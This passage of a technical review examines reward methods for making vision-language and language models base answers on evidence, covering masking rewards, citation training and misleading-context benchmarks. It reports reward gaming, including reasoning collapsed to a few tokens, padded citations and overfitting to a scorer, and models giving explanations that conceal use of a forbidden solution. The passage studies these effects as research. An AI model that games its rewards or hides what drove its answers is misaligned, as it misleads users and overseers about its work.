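All these methods assume that a model relies on the regions it attends to. For some heads, there is good causal evidence of this. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) studied the same base model as Berger and colleagues, using six-panel comic strips. They found 100 heads, out of 1,152, whose attention follows the panel the model is describing. When they forced these heads to attend to a different panel, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Doing the same to random heads did not redirect the answer, and doing it to every head produced gibberish.

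Which heads a method rewards therefore matters a great deal, and an average over a whole layer can hide the heads that influence which region the model describes. The experiment also tests only which region the model describes, not whether it reads that region correctly.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the deeper layers of several models attend more to the evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer is wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, on questions about whether an object is present. In about 15% of them, attention was tightly focused on the right object. The model could attend only to a chair and still answer that there was no chair. About 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether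 the day is rainy. A reward for focused attention would penalize those answers even though they are correct.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) traces one such failure through a model's layers. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, the model attended closely to the dog. The probability of the correct answer, "yes", rose over the first ten layers but fell sharply at layer 14, and the model answered "no". More attention to the dog would probably not have helped, because the error arose after the model had taken in the information.

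In other cases, too little attention seems to be part of the problem. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained a small model to play games and navigate, rewarding only success at the task. Average attention per image token rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average over all tokens, and the model also got better at questions about what was on the screen. They then took the model from before this training and added a constant to its attention scores for every image token in the deeper layers. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1 to 5 points across four environments, including from 28.9% to 33.9% for counting holes in a frozen lake. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by up to about 11 points, so attention explains at most part of the gain. The constant adds no information about the image and doesn't change the ranking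 of image patches within each head, so it can only help the model use what it has already extracted.

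## Does testing one piece of evidence against others remove false credit?

PAPO can give a model credit for reacting to the background or to the mask. *Evidence-RL* tries to remove this false credit with a control. It hides the region thought to hold the evidence, then hides other regions of the same size, and rewards the model only for the difference in its reactions.

### From a hidden region to a reward

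For each training question, the method takes an object's box from COCO, a large collection of labeled photographs. It then draws three random boxes of the same area that barely overlap with the object's. It scores each sampled answer y as follows:

1. Hide a region R by replacing the internal vectors of its image patches with the average of neighboring ones.
2. Measure s(R), the drop in the log-probability of y when R is hidden.
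3. Do this for the object's region E and for the three comparison regions. Call the mean of the three comparison drops μ and their standard deviation σ.
4. Compute a margin between −1 and 1: m = tanh( (s(E) − μ) / (σ + ε) ), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
5. Turn the margin into a gate between 0 and 1: g(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh(m / 0.2)).
6. Compute the reward: C · g(m) + 0.1 · m, where C is the score for correctness.

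Suppose a model samples two correct answers, each with C = 0.7, and hiding the comparison regions lowers the log-probability of each answer by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats. These drops have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.082.

| Answer | Drop when the evidence is hidden | Margin m | Gate g(m) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the region | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Does not especially depend on it | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

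A reward for correctness alone would treat these answers equally. The paper gives a similar example, in which two responses correctly answer "4" to a question about wheels. One assumes that a sedan has two wheels in front and two behind, and gets a reward of 0.11. The other counts the wheels in the picture and gets 0.78.

The appendix defines the correctness score as a weighted sum of a score for the final answer (weight 0.3) and a score for the whole response (weight 0.7). Both are computed from log-probabilities, so even this part of the reward is not simply 1 or 0 and depends partly on the model's own confidence.

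### False credit that cancels, and false credit that survives

The subtraction cancels a general reaction to masking. If a model loses 2 nats of confidence whenever anything is masked, masking the evidence region produces the same drop as masking the comparison regions. The margin is then zero, the gate is 0.5, and the model gains no advantage from the reaction. Sensitivity to scenery also brings little advantage, because the comparison regions contain scenery too.

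A model can still get credit for being sensitive to the right object for the wrong reason. Suppose a model is asked how many wheels a vehicle has, recognizes a car, and answers "4" because cars usually have four. Hiding the car lowers the model's confidence because it can no longer identify the vehicle, while hiding patches of road and sky changes nothing. The model gets full credit without counting the wheels. A model that gives the customary date whenever a contract has a payment clause fails in the same way.

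Another problem is that dividing by σ makes the margin depend on how unusual the drop is rather than how large it is. If the comparison drops are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and the evidence drop is 0.14, the margin is almost 1, although hiding the evidence cuts the answer's probability by only 13%. Three comparison regions also give a noisy estimate. If all four drops were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the gate would exceed 0.9 about 44% of the time and fall below 0.1 just as often.

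The method can also deny deserved credit. To tell whether a cup is left of a plate, a model needs to see both. If a comparison region covers the plate, hiding it lowers the answer's probability, which raises μ and shrinks the margin. Spatial questions like this make up 43% of the training set. When the right answer is that the picture has no remote control, no single region contains the evidence. *Evidence-RL* handles such yes-or-no questions separately.

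The sample training questions in the appendix also give the coordinates of the region to examine, as in a question about poles "within the slope area at [0, 126, 500, 203]". On questions like these, the model can learn to read a region better, but it doesn't have to find the region.

### Checks on the score itself

Several checks suggest that the score follows the evidence on average. When the researchers replaced the object's box with a random object's box, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. In a model that had not yet trained on the reward, hiding the proposed evidence lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.534 on average, while hiding random regions lowered it by 0.566 and hiding objects of the wrong kind lowered it by 0.319.

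The score is much less reliable for individual questions. Hiding the evidence region had a larger effect than hiding the average comparison region in 63.4% of counting samples, where chance would give about 50%. With blank images, the share fell to 40.4%. So for more than a third of counting questions, the reward would favor answers that depend less on the marked object.

The trained model also responds differently when the image is blank. When asked to choose the mass of a cement truck from 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces, the original model chose 20 tons, while the trained model replied "Cannot determine from image". The paper presents this reply as the intended behavior, but the original answer would serve a user better because general knowledge is enough to answer the question. Average accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by only 0.27 points, so the training did not broadly reduce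 the model's use of knowledge.

*DeFacto* (2025) trains this kind of caution directly. It rewards "Unknown" when the evidence is masked and penalizes guesses, correct ones most heavily. It also rewards correct answers when a random region is masked, so a model can't succeed by answering "Unknown" whenever it detects a mask. But the model could still learn to answer from habit whenever the relevant object is visible.

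### Results on nine benchmarks

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Evidence-RL* raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 67.1%. Published models trained with PAPO and VPPO averaged 63.8% and 63.5%. PAPO led on two of the five benchmarks that the paper classifies as grounding tests, with 90.9% against 88.9% on CountBench and 64.8% against 63.3% on SpatialEval. These models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

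The result most relevant to grounding comes from FREAK, a test that uses pictures that contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle. Accuracy rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, while PAPO reached 12.8%. But SophiaVL-R1, which rewards good reasoning without hiding any part of the image, reached 24.2%, so a large gain on FREAK evidently doesn't require comparing regions.

The method also improved the average on three other models, by 4.6, 1.3 and 11.3 points. All four models belong to the Qwen family.

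The largest of these gains was on Qwen3.5-9B. For a controlled comparison, the researchers also trained this model with each reward on the same 15,314 questions for 2,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | VPPO | PAPO | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 93.9 |
| SpatialEval | 52.7 | 40.5 | 38.3 | 8.6 | 54.4 |
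| HallusionBench | 47.2 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 73.1 |
| FREAK | 10.0 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| MathVista | 80.0 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 14.0 | 83.8 |
| MMBench | 88.0 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 44.9 | 88.6 |
| MMMU | 66.2 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 75.7 |
| ScienceQA | 90.8 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
| Average | 62.46 | 61.22 | 60.68 | 41.07 | 73.80 |

*Evidence-RL* beat training on correctness alone on every benchmark, by an average of 12.58 points. About a third of that lead comes from MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, where the correctness-only run fell 30 points below the untrained model. Without MMMU, the average lead is 9.2 points.

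Correctness-only training also pushed four other benchmarks below the untrained model. Avoiding losses on all five benchmarks accounts for 7.4 of the 12.58 points. This is a benefit, but it is different from learning to use evidence better. Training on photographs of everyday objects is unlikely to improve the use of evidence enough to decide 40% of college-level questions. The evidence reward more likely prevented damage that the training recipe otherwise caused, since VPPO and PAPO also lost about 30 points on MMMU.

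The results on VLMsAreBlind, which tests perception of simple shapes, support the method least. All the trained models did far better than the untrained one, but adding the evidence reward raised the score only 0.2 points above training on correctness alone.

PAPO's average of 41.07 is low mainly because its training failed. The model fell into repetitive loops and hit its 24,000-token limit in 58% of cases. On CountBench, HallusionBench and FREAK, it scored about as well as VPPO. The average is therefore poor evidence of how a stable version of PAPO would compare.

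The gain over the untrained model also depends on how the researchers tested that model. Mirai Labs' *Mirai's Qwen3.5-9B Medium Quantization* lists the developer's results for Qwen3.5-9B, including 78.4% on MMMU, 93.7% on VLMsAreBlind and 97.2% on CountBench. All three are higher than the scores after *Evidence-RL*'s training, possibly because the test settings differed, since the developer's model reasons at length by default. The untrained model's VLMsAreBlind score in *Evidence-RL* may also be a copying error, because the paper gives the same figure, 46.44%, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neither problem affects the comparison between the trained models.

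### The missing random-box run

*Evidence-RL* does not report training a model with random boxes in place of the proposed evidence, in its main text or appendices. It uses random boxes only to check the score. This matters because random cues worked as well as the right ones with HINT and SCR, although those methods used different rewards.

Random boxes would bring the average margin close to zero, but individual margins would still vary, and the steep gate would turn small differences into large differences in reward. That variation alone could help training. In the paper's diagnostics, correctness alone gave every answer in a group the same reward about 95% of the time, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. The evidence reward cut this share to 3.5%. A run with random boxes would show how much of the 12.58-point gain came from breaking ties in reward and how much from the evidence.

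Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) ran this kind of control on a different reward in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They trained Molmo 2, an open model, on physics problems and rewarded it for attending to the non-white parts of the image. The average score was 11.5% with a mask of those parts and 11.4% to 12.1% with four kinds of random mask. Adding random noise to the attention values instead lowered the score to between 4.8% and 6.6%. The reward therefore had to reflect the model's real attention, but the location of the mask made no clear difference.

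Two things weaken this evidence against *Evidence-RL*. Non-white pixels include labels, arrows and irrelevant objects, so even the "right" mask only roughly located the evidence. The attention reward also added only 0.8 points to rewards for format and accuracy, which left little room for one mask to outperform another.

*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) masks half the image and uses the answers to the masked version as negative examples. A 3B model averaged 51.6 when the masks targeted the patches most important to the question and 50.8 when they were random. Targeting the masks seems to help slightly here, but most of the performance does not depend on it.

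In *VisExMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) used a comparison of regions much like *Evidence-RL*'s to train models that check captions against images. They required the model's support for a true claim to fall more when they hid the evidence than when they hid a matched random region. They also required the evidence alone to support the claim better than the random region alone.

The table compares training with this objective alone, with an objective for correct judgments alone, and with both together. It shows the average gain in points over the previous training stage on five benchmarks.

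| Objective | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Dependence on the evidence region | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Both | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The combination worked best, which supports rewarding evidence and correctness together, as *Evidence-RL* does. But the previous stage produced larger gains, 8.8 points for the smaller model and 9.0 for the larger. In that stage, Roy and colleagues changed one detail in a caption or image, such as turning "two dogs" into "three dogs", and trained the model to change its judgment. The stages ran in sequence, so the later one had less room for improvement. Still, unlike hiding a region, training on changed content directly targets the requirement that an answer follow the evidence.

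### How the reasoning shrank to 3.6 tokens

*Evidence-RL* tested two versions of its reward, one that averaged the evidence margin over the whole chain of reasoning and one that applied it only to the final answer. The averaged version reached a higher training reward, but its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the answer-only version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, the model trained with the averaged version wrote "The beds/2".

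As with Self-Saliency, averaging created an incentive to delete low-scoring words, since a model can raise its average this way without examining the picture any more carefully. Scoring only the final answer prevents this, because adding or deleting connecting words in the reasoning no longer directly changes the score.

The shorter reasoning did little harm to accuracy. The averaged version gained 10.6 points over the untrained model, compared with 11.3 for the answer-only version. It scored higher than the answer-only version on FREAK (30.4% against 23.1%) but lower on MMMU (68.2% against 75.7%). Most of the improvement remained even though the gaming removed most of the visible reasoning, so benchmark averages alone would not have revealed the gaming.

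The final-answer score may still give a larger margin to explanations that leave the count unstated. If the model has already written "so that's two beds", it can copy the answer from its own text, so hiding the beds may barely lower the probability of "2". This can happen only if the calculation keeps the reasoning in the model's input. The published formula includes only the image and the question. If those are the only inputs, two responses with the same final answer could differ in margin only through the random choice of comparison regions. In practice, the answer-only model continued to count objects in its written reasoning.

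The published samples show that a higher reward does not always mean better reasoning. Three responses gave "2" as the number of non-blue colored elements on a fruit sticker. The one with the highest reward, 0.92, listed three colors: orange, white and black. Another listed two, orange and green, and got 0.57.

### Can a reward based only on text teach grounding?

*Evidence-RL* argues that a reward computed only from text cannot distinguish grounded answers from lucky guesses. Let Q be the question, Y the model's answer, S the reward and G whether the answer is grounded. If the reward depends on the image only through Q and Y, then:

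MI(S; G | Q, Y) = 0

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The equation means that once we know the question and the answer, the reward reveals nothing more about whether the answer is grounded. Two responses with the same text must get the same reward, even if one came from the picture and the other from habit. The argument works for a judge that checks a response without access to the image.

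It does not apply in the same way to a correctness reward, because the right answer depends on the image. "Four wheels" can be correct for one photograph and wrong for another. Correctness does not distinguish a lucky guess from a careful count on a single photograph, but over many photographs their rewards differ. If every question appears with two pictures that have different answers, a model that always gives the habitual answer can be right at most half the time, while one that reads the pictures can be right every time.

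The paper also proves that no reward based on the image, question and answer can distinguish two models that behave identically on all the training data but differ in grounding. This is true, but whoever chooses the data can include pictures on which the two models would give different answers. The paper then shows that an evidence score adds information about grounding, but it does so by assuming that the score is informative. Whether the score is informative enough to improve training has to be tested.

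Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested what models learn from a reward for correct answers on different kinds of data. Their results on ordinary geometry problems support the worry about shortcuts. When they replaced every training image with a gray canvas and then tested on real images, a 3B model still made 52% of the gain it made when trained on real images, and a 7B model made 78%. Much of what the models learned from the reward therefore did not come from the pictures.

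They then built a training set in which guessing almost always failed. Each question was about a plot of labeled points, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one version of the plot, the lowest point was at (−1, −1), and in another it was at (6, −1), so the correct answer changed from −1 to 6. In other pairs of plots, a different point became the lowest, or the plot changed but the answer stayed the same. Without the image, the original 7B model was right 0.3% of the time.

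The reward gave half its weight to a correct answer and half to using the required format, with no term for input sensitivity. Accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps of GRPO. In a separate test that counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. This is strong evidence that the answers depended on the content of the plots.

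Training on gray canvases produced almost none of this improvement. After 30 steps, models trained with real images led by 35 points on average over four runs. Ye, Jiang and colleagues also trained a model with the same reward but added a caption containing the answer to each prompt, so the model didn't need to read the plot. It continued to earn high rewards, but when tested with the image alone, it had gained only 12 points, compared with 32 for training without captions.

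These experiments show that a model can learn to use visual evidence without being rewarded for depending on the image. The setting is narrow, though, because coordinate plots make it easy to change one fact and know the new answer. Training only on the plots lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture with one-third plots avoided that loss and kept over 80% of the gain in finding points.

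*Evidence-RL* may still help on ordinary photographs, where such pairs are harder to make and many questions have predictable answers. Its correctness-only run used data of that kind, so the run doesn't show how much the evidence reward would add on data where guessing already fails.

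## Does the same hold for language models that answer from documents?

Documents are easier to edit than photographs. An experimenter can delete a sentence or change a date, and usually knows which answer the edited text supports. This makes it easier to train language models to depend on their evidence, and to check whether they do. But unlike most photographs, a document can be wrong, and a model that has learned to follow its documents may follow a false one.

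### Citations chosen by ablation

A citation tells readers which sentences an answer supposedly came from. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to choose citations by removing the cited sentences and measuring the effect on its own probabilities. Let C be the document, r a statement in the model's answer, and E the sentences cited for it. The reward adds the drop in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed to the change when only they remain. These are logarithmic versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the terms for the whole document again cancel:

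reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model gives "30 June" a probability of 0.8 with the whole contract, 0.75 with the payment clause alone, and 0.2 with everything except the clause. The reward for citing the clause is ln(0.75 / 0.2), or 1.32 nats. The reward for citing the supplier's address would be negative, because the rest of the contract indicates the date and the address alone does not.

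Training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and cites sentences after each statement.
2. For each statement, it samples ten alternative citations and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. The original response and the same response with the new citations form a pair.
4. Preference training makes the second version more likely relative to the first.

On five datasets, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9. F1 here combines how fully the citations support the statements with how many of the citations are relevant. Sampling and re-ranking citations again at test time raised it to 79.1. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8.

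That is what we should expect, because the two responses in a pair contain the same statements. The training teaches the model to report its reliance on the document, but not to change that reliance. If the model would state a fact from memory without the document, step 2 still picks the best available citation, however low its reward. The F1 score wouldn't reveal this either, because GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support the statement, not whether they caused the model to make it.

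The model can also raise its reward by citing more text, because longer citations tend to score higher. When Chuang and colleagues trained on the pairs without correcting for this, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on one dataset fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They then padded the shorter citations in the rejected responses with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished rejected responses from preferred ones, and F1 rose to 71.5. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, however, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4.

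Rewarding citations during reinforcement learning may not improve answers either. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports, using a citation reward alongside detailed grading criteria. Two runs continued from the same checkpoint. The run with the citation reward averaged 60.6, and the run without it averaged 61.2.

### Rewarding reasoning that repeats the evidence

Models that reason about long documents often copy large stretches of them. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic problems hidden in 64,000 tokens of text. More than half of the ten-token sequences in its reasoning came word for word from the prompt. In most of the models they tested, when the answer was correct, more of the copied text came from the evidence and less from the filler.

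Their method, GEAR, rewards this selectivity:

R = correct + 0.1 · overlap(evidence) − 0.3 · overlap(everything else)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the given part of the prompt. The method requires the location of the evidence, which the generating program records for synthetic problems. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues first choose one to three passages and then have a language model write a question answerable from those passages.

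The paper explains that the first overlap term cannot stop a model from copying everything, since the copied text would include the evidence. Suppose the reasoning contains 1,000 three-token sequences, of which 50 match the evidence and none match the filler. The model then replaces 500 sequences of its own wording with text copied indiscriminately, a tenth of which is evidence. Overlap with the evidence rises from 5% to 10%, which adds 0.005 to the reward. Copying only evidence would add more, but a model that can't yet tell evidence from filler still gains by copying anything. The penalty for overlap with filler reverses this incentive, because the 450 filler sequences reduce the reward by 0.135.

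The table shows average accuracy on benchmarks not used in training.

| Model and context limit | Correctness only | Plus evidence overlap | Plus overlap and penalty (GEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 32,000 tokens | 78.5 | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| 27B, 32,000 tokens | 80.6 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| 35B, 32,000 tokens | 80.2 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| 9B, 128,000 tokens | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| 27B, 128,000 tokens | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
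| 35B, 128,000 tokens | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |

The evidence term alone made every model worse, by up to 8.3 points. On Ruler, a test of finding items planted in long texts, it lengthened the 35B model's reasoning from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. The share of copied text hardly changed, so the model copied about twice as much in total. GEAR cut the reasoning to 2,066 tokens and the copied share from 36% to 27%. The penalty alone didn't work either, leaving the 9B model at 72.0.

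Ruler gives the best evidence that the models learned to find things in the text, because general knowledge helps little there. At 128,000 tokens, GEAR raised the 9B model's score from 84.1 to 90.8. Some of this gain may come from wasting fewer tokens, since models that copy too much can run out of space before answering. Fang and colleagues varied the weights and the length of the matching sequences, but a run with random passages marked as evidence would show more directly how much the labels contribute. The overlap score can't show that a model used what it quoted.

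### Scores computed outside the policy

GEAR counts matching words, so the policy can't raise its reward merely by changing its probabilities on ablated inputs. A separate, frozen model offers the same protection and can judge meaning as well. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used one to train models on heart diagnoses and legal questions. (Despite the name, this work is unrelated to the image method *Evidence-RL*.) The frozen model compares the policy's reasoning r with each section s of a patient's record:

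g(s) = P(s entails r) − P(s contradicts r)

The method keeps the g(s) value furthest from zero, rescales it to a range of 0 to 1, and gives it twice the weight of the reward for a correct diagnosis. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model's share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and its F1 score for diagnosis rose from 37.0 to 54.5.

Training without the entailment reward gave an even higher F1, 57.5, so the reward does not explain the more accurate diagnoses. Adding it raised the average entailment score from 56.4 to 77.0 but lowered F1 by three points, so its main effect was to make the reasoning agree more closely with the record.

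Even with a frozen scorer, the policy can learn wording that this particular scorer rates highly. Tamo and colleagues checked for this with a second entailment model. Across five trained models, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5.3 to 29.8 points under the original scorer, but by only 1.0 to 16.0 points under the second. They attribute the smaller gains to the second model's lack of medical training, but some overfitting to the first scorer would produce the same pattern.

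Like citations, entailment doesn't show what caused the answer. A model that guessed a common diagnosis from the patient's age and then listed symptoms that fit it would get the same reward as one that worked from the symptoms. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the record is right, as Tamo and colleagues acknowledge.

A more behavioral check is to ask questions that the documents cannot answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for correct statements, for citations that passed an entailment check, and for refusing when the documents lacked the answer. A combined score for correctness, citations and refusals rose by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 for models that don't. However, the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning fell from 62.5 to 51.3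 on one dataset.

A model that ignores its documents has no basis for choosing when to refuse, so better refusals are evidence that a model's behavior depends on its documents. But *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that refusal training can also teach a shortcut. When the answerable and unanswerable examples come from different datasets, a model may learn to recognize the dataset instead of judging whether the document contains enough to answer.

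### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

The scorer can also receive the causal information that the text leaves out. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this in two settings where the prompt contains something the model must not use. In Math Book, the prompt includes the solution to the problem and an instruction not to consult it. In BiasQA, the model chooses "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentions a profession, and the prompt forbids stereotypes.

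Ferreira and colleagues scored the responses with reward models, which stand in for human judges and are given only the prompt and the response. A reward model favors a correct answer whose explanation hides the forbidden source. When they sampled 16 responses to each math problem and kept the one a reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged using the forbidden solution fell from 2.2% to 1.2%.

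Their remedy works as follows:

1. Replace the forbidden information with something harmless, such as the solution to another problem or the word "person".
2. Ask the question again. If the answer changes, treat the forbidden information as a cause of the original answer.
3. Add a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used it.
4. Have the reward model score the response with this admission attached.

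A narrower version adds the admission only when the forbidden information pointed to the original answer and not to the new one. The scores then determine which responses the model learns to prefer.

The table shows the percentage of misleading explanations. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as misleading if the model gave the answer suggested by the forbidden information only when that information was present, and did not admit using it. The figures are based on the majority of 16 sampled responses.

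| Training | Math Book, smaller reward model | Math Book, larger reward model | BiasQA, smaller reward model | BiasQA, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.6 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary scores | 35.8 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| Admission after any changed answer | 33.5 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Admission in the narrower version | 29.9 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |

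The admissions helped in all eight comparisons here when the model sampled its responses, and in six of eight when it gave its single most likely response. Both exceptions were on Math Book with the larger reward model. On Math Book, even the improved models still misled more often than the model had before preference training.

This approach is the reverse of training for sensitivity, because it penalizes the model for depending on part of the input. It also tests dependence by replacing the information rather than removing it, so the model is less likely to be reacting just to a gap in the prompt. But an answer can change by chance when a model is uncertain, and someone has to know in advance which information to replace.

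### The cost of following documents

A model that follows altered evidence meets the third condition for grounding if the question is about what the document says. But users often want to know what is true, and in that case following the altered evidence can be a mistake.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, deliberately trained models to follow false passages. One passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The model learns to prefer "Željko Komšić" to "Charles III" as the answer to who leads Moore's country. On simpler questions with one false fact, training raised the share of false answers taken from the passage from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama-3-8B. The share of true answers fell from 43.3% to 11.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 44.3% to 12.7% for Llama-3-8B.

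This is strong evidence that training can make answers depend on what a document says, since the models gave the specific answer each altered passage supported. Bi and colleagues count this as success because they wanted models to defer to their documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses the same dataset for a similar purpose. *Search From the Start* (2026) introduces this reliance earlier, by pretraining a model with a search tool. The paper's tests include a passage that gives Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879, and the paper concludes that the model relies more strongly on what it retrieves.

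Models can become more dependent on documents even when they aren't trained on false ones. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on exam questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each prompt included eight short texts. In one version of the training, all eight were relevant and supported the right answer; in another, all eight came from an unrelated subject. At test time, the texts supported the right answer, steered the model toward a wrong one, or were absent. The table shows accuracy in percent after training with irrelevant and with relevant texts.

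| Model size | Supporting texts | Misleading texts | No texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 | 28.6 → 23.2 |
| 1.7B | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 | 40.6 → 37.0 |
| 4B | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 | 54.4 → 49.1 |
| 8B | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 | 57.6 → 55.9 |
| 14B | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 | 64.7 → 58.4 |

Training with relevant texts raised the largest model's score by 3.5 points when the texts were right and lowered it by 14.5 when they were wrong. If every question came with one kind of text or the other, this training would raise the overall score only if fewer than about 19% of the texts were wrong. For the smallest model, which has much less stored knowledge, the threshold is 61%.

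The training texts were never misleading, so training didn't reward the model for checking them. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the feed-forward layers separately in the three smallest models. Feed-forward layers process each token on its own, and researchers often associate them with stored knowledge. Training only the attention layers gave 2 to 9 points higher accuracy with supporting texts than training only the feed-forward layers, but 6 to 12 points lower accuracy with misleading texts. The same change in the model seems to produce both the benefit and the harm.

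Making a language model rely more on documents doesn't guarantee that it reads them better either. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) examined existing methods for making models follow retrieved passages. The most effective method reduced the errors it targeted by 8.6% on average, but it also increased misreadings of the passages by as much as 12.8%.

### Learning when to trust a document

Evidence is mixed on whether larger, better-informed models are more likely to resist false documents. Bi and colleagues found that larger and newer models tended to follow false passages less. *When Context Misleads* (2026), which used misleading worked examples, found the opposite trend. From the 0.6-billion to the 14-billion Qwen3 base model, accuracy on a test of learning from context rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the share of answers that resisted misleading context fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted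 in only 13.6% of cases.

Whether a model follows a passage also depends on how well it has learned the fact in question. *When to Trust Context* (2025) moved the answers in passages further and further from the truth. The model soon stopped following the passage on facts it had learned well, but on facts it had learned poorly, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time even when the error was extreme. Models are therefore least protected against false passages on the questions for which they most need documents.

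Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested models on the same questions with no context and with misleading, correct and irrelevant context. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% with no context to 86.1% with misleading context, and Seed 1.8's fell from 93.3% to 56.7%. The test needs correct context too, because without it a model that ignored all context would look robust.

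The SCOPE training method collects questions that a model answers correctly until a misleading context is added. It pairs a correct response with the wrong one, and trains the model to prefer the correct response in all four contexts equally. The share of correct answers that misleading context turned wrong fell from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen3-4B, and from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy did not fall in any of the other three contexts. Training Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading contexts made it slightly more resistant to them, but sharply reduced its accuracy when the context was correct.

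SCOPE's balance has a limit. The preferred response is the same in all four contexts, so a model that could already answer correctly could satisfy the training by ignoring every document. Sun and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with correct context, so their models evidently did not ignore documents entirely. But the questions are mostly ones the model already answers correctly, so the training offers little practice at using a document to correct a wrong answer. For example, if the parties to a contract moved the due date last week, the model needs to use the new date even though it contradicts what the model learned in training.

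## Which tests separate use of evidence from mere sensitivity?

In the contract example, changing the due date separated models that read the clause from those that only reacted to its presence. Researchers have built similar tests for images. They have also built tests that remove the evidence or change something irrelevant, and each kind of test rules out different failures.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

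*FREAK*, one of the benchmarks used for *Evidence-RL*, contains 1,786 pictures with one surprising detail each. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) made them by generating ordinary pictures and having an editing model change one thing, such as swapping the red and green lights of a traffic signal. A model that answers from its prior will give the ordinary answer, so they recorded how often models gave that answer as well as how often models were right.

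The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for undergraduates. Both were warned that the pictures might be counterintuitive. In about three quarters of its errors, Gemini gave the ordinary answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

Yin and colleagues also tested models on the unedited pictures for some of the multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right on 90.3% of the originals but only 36.3% of the edited versions, so it got both right in at most 36.3% of the pairs. Its high score on the originals is weak evidence that it used the pictures, because the prior would give the same answers.

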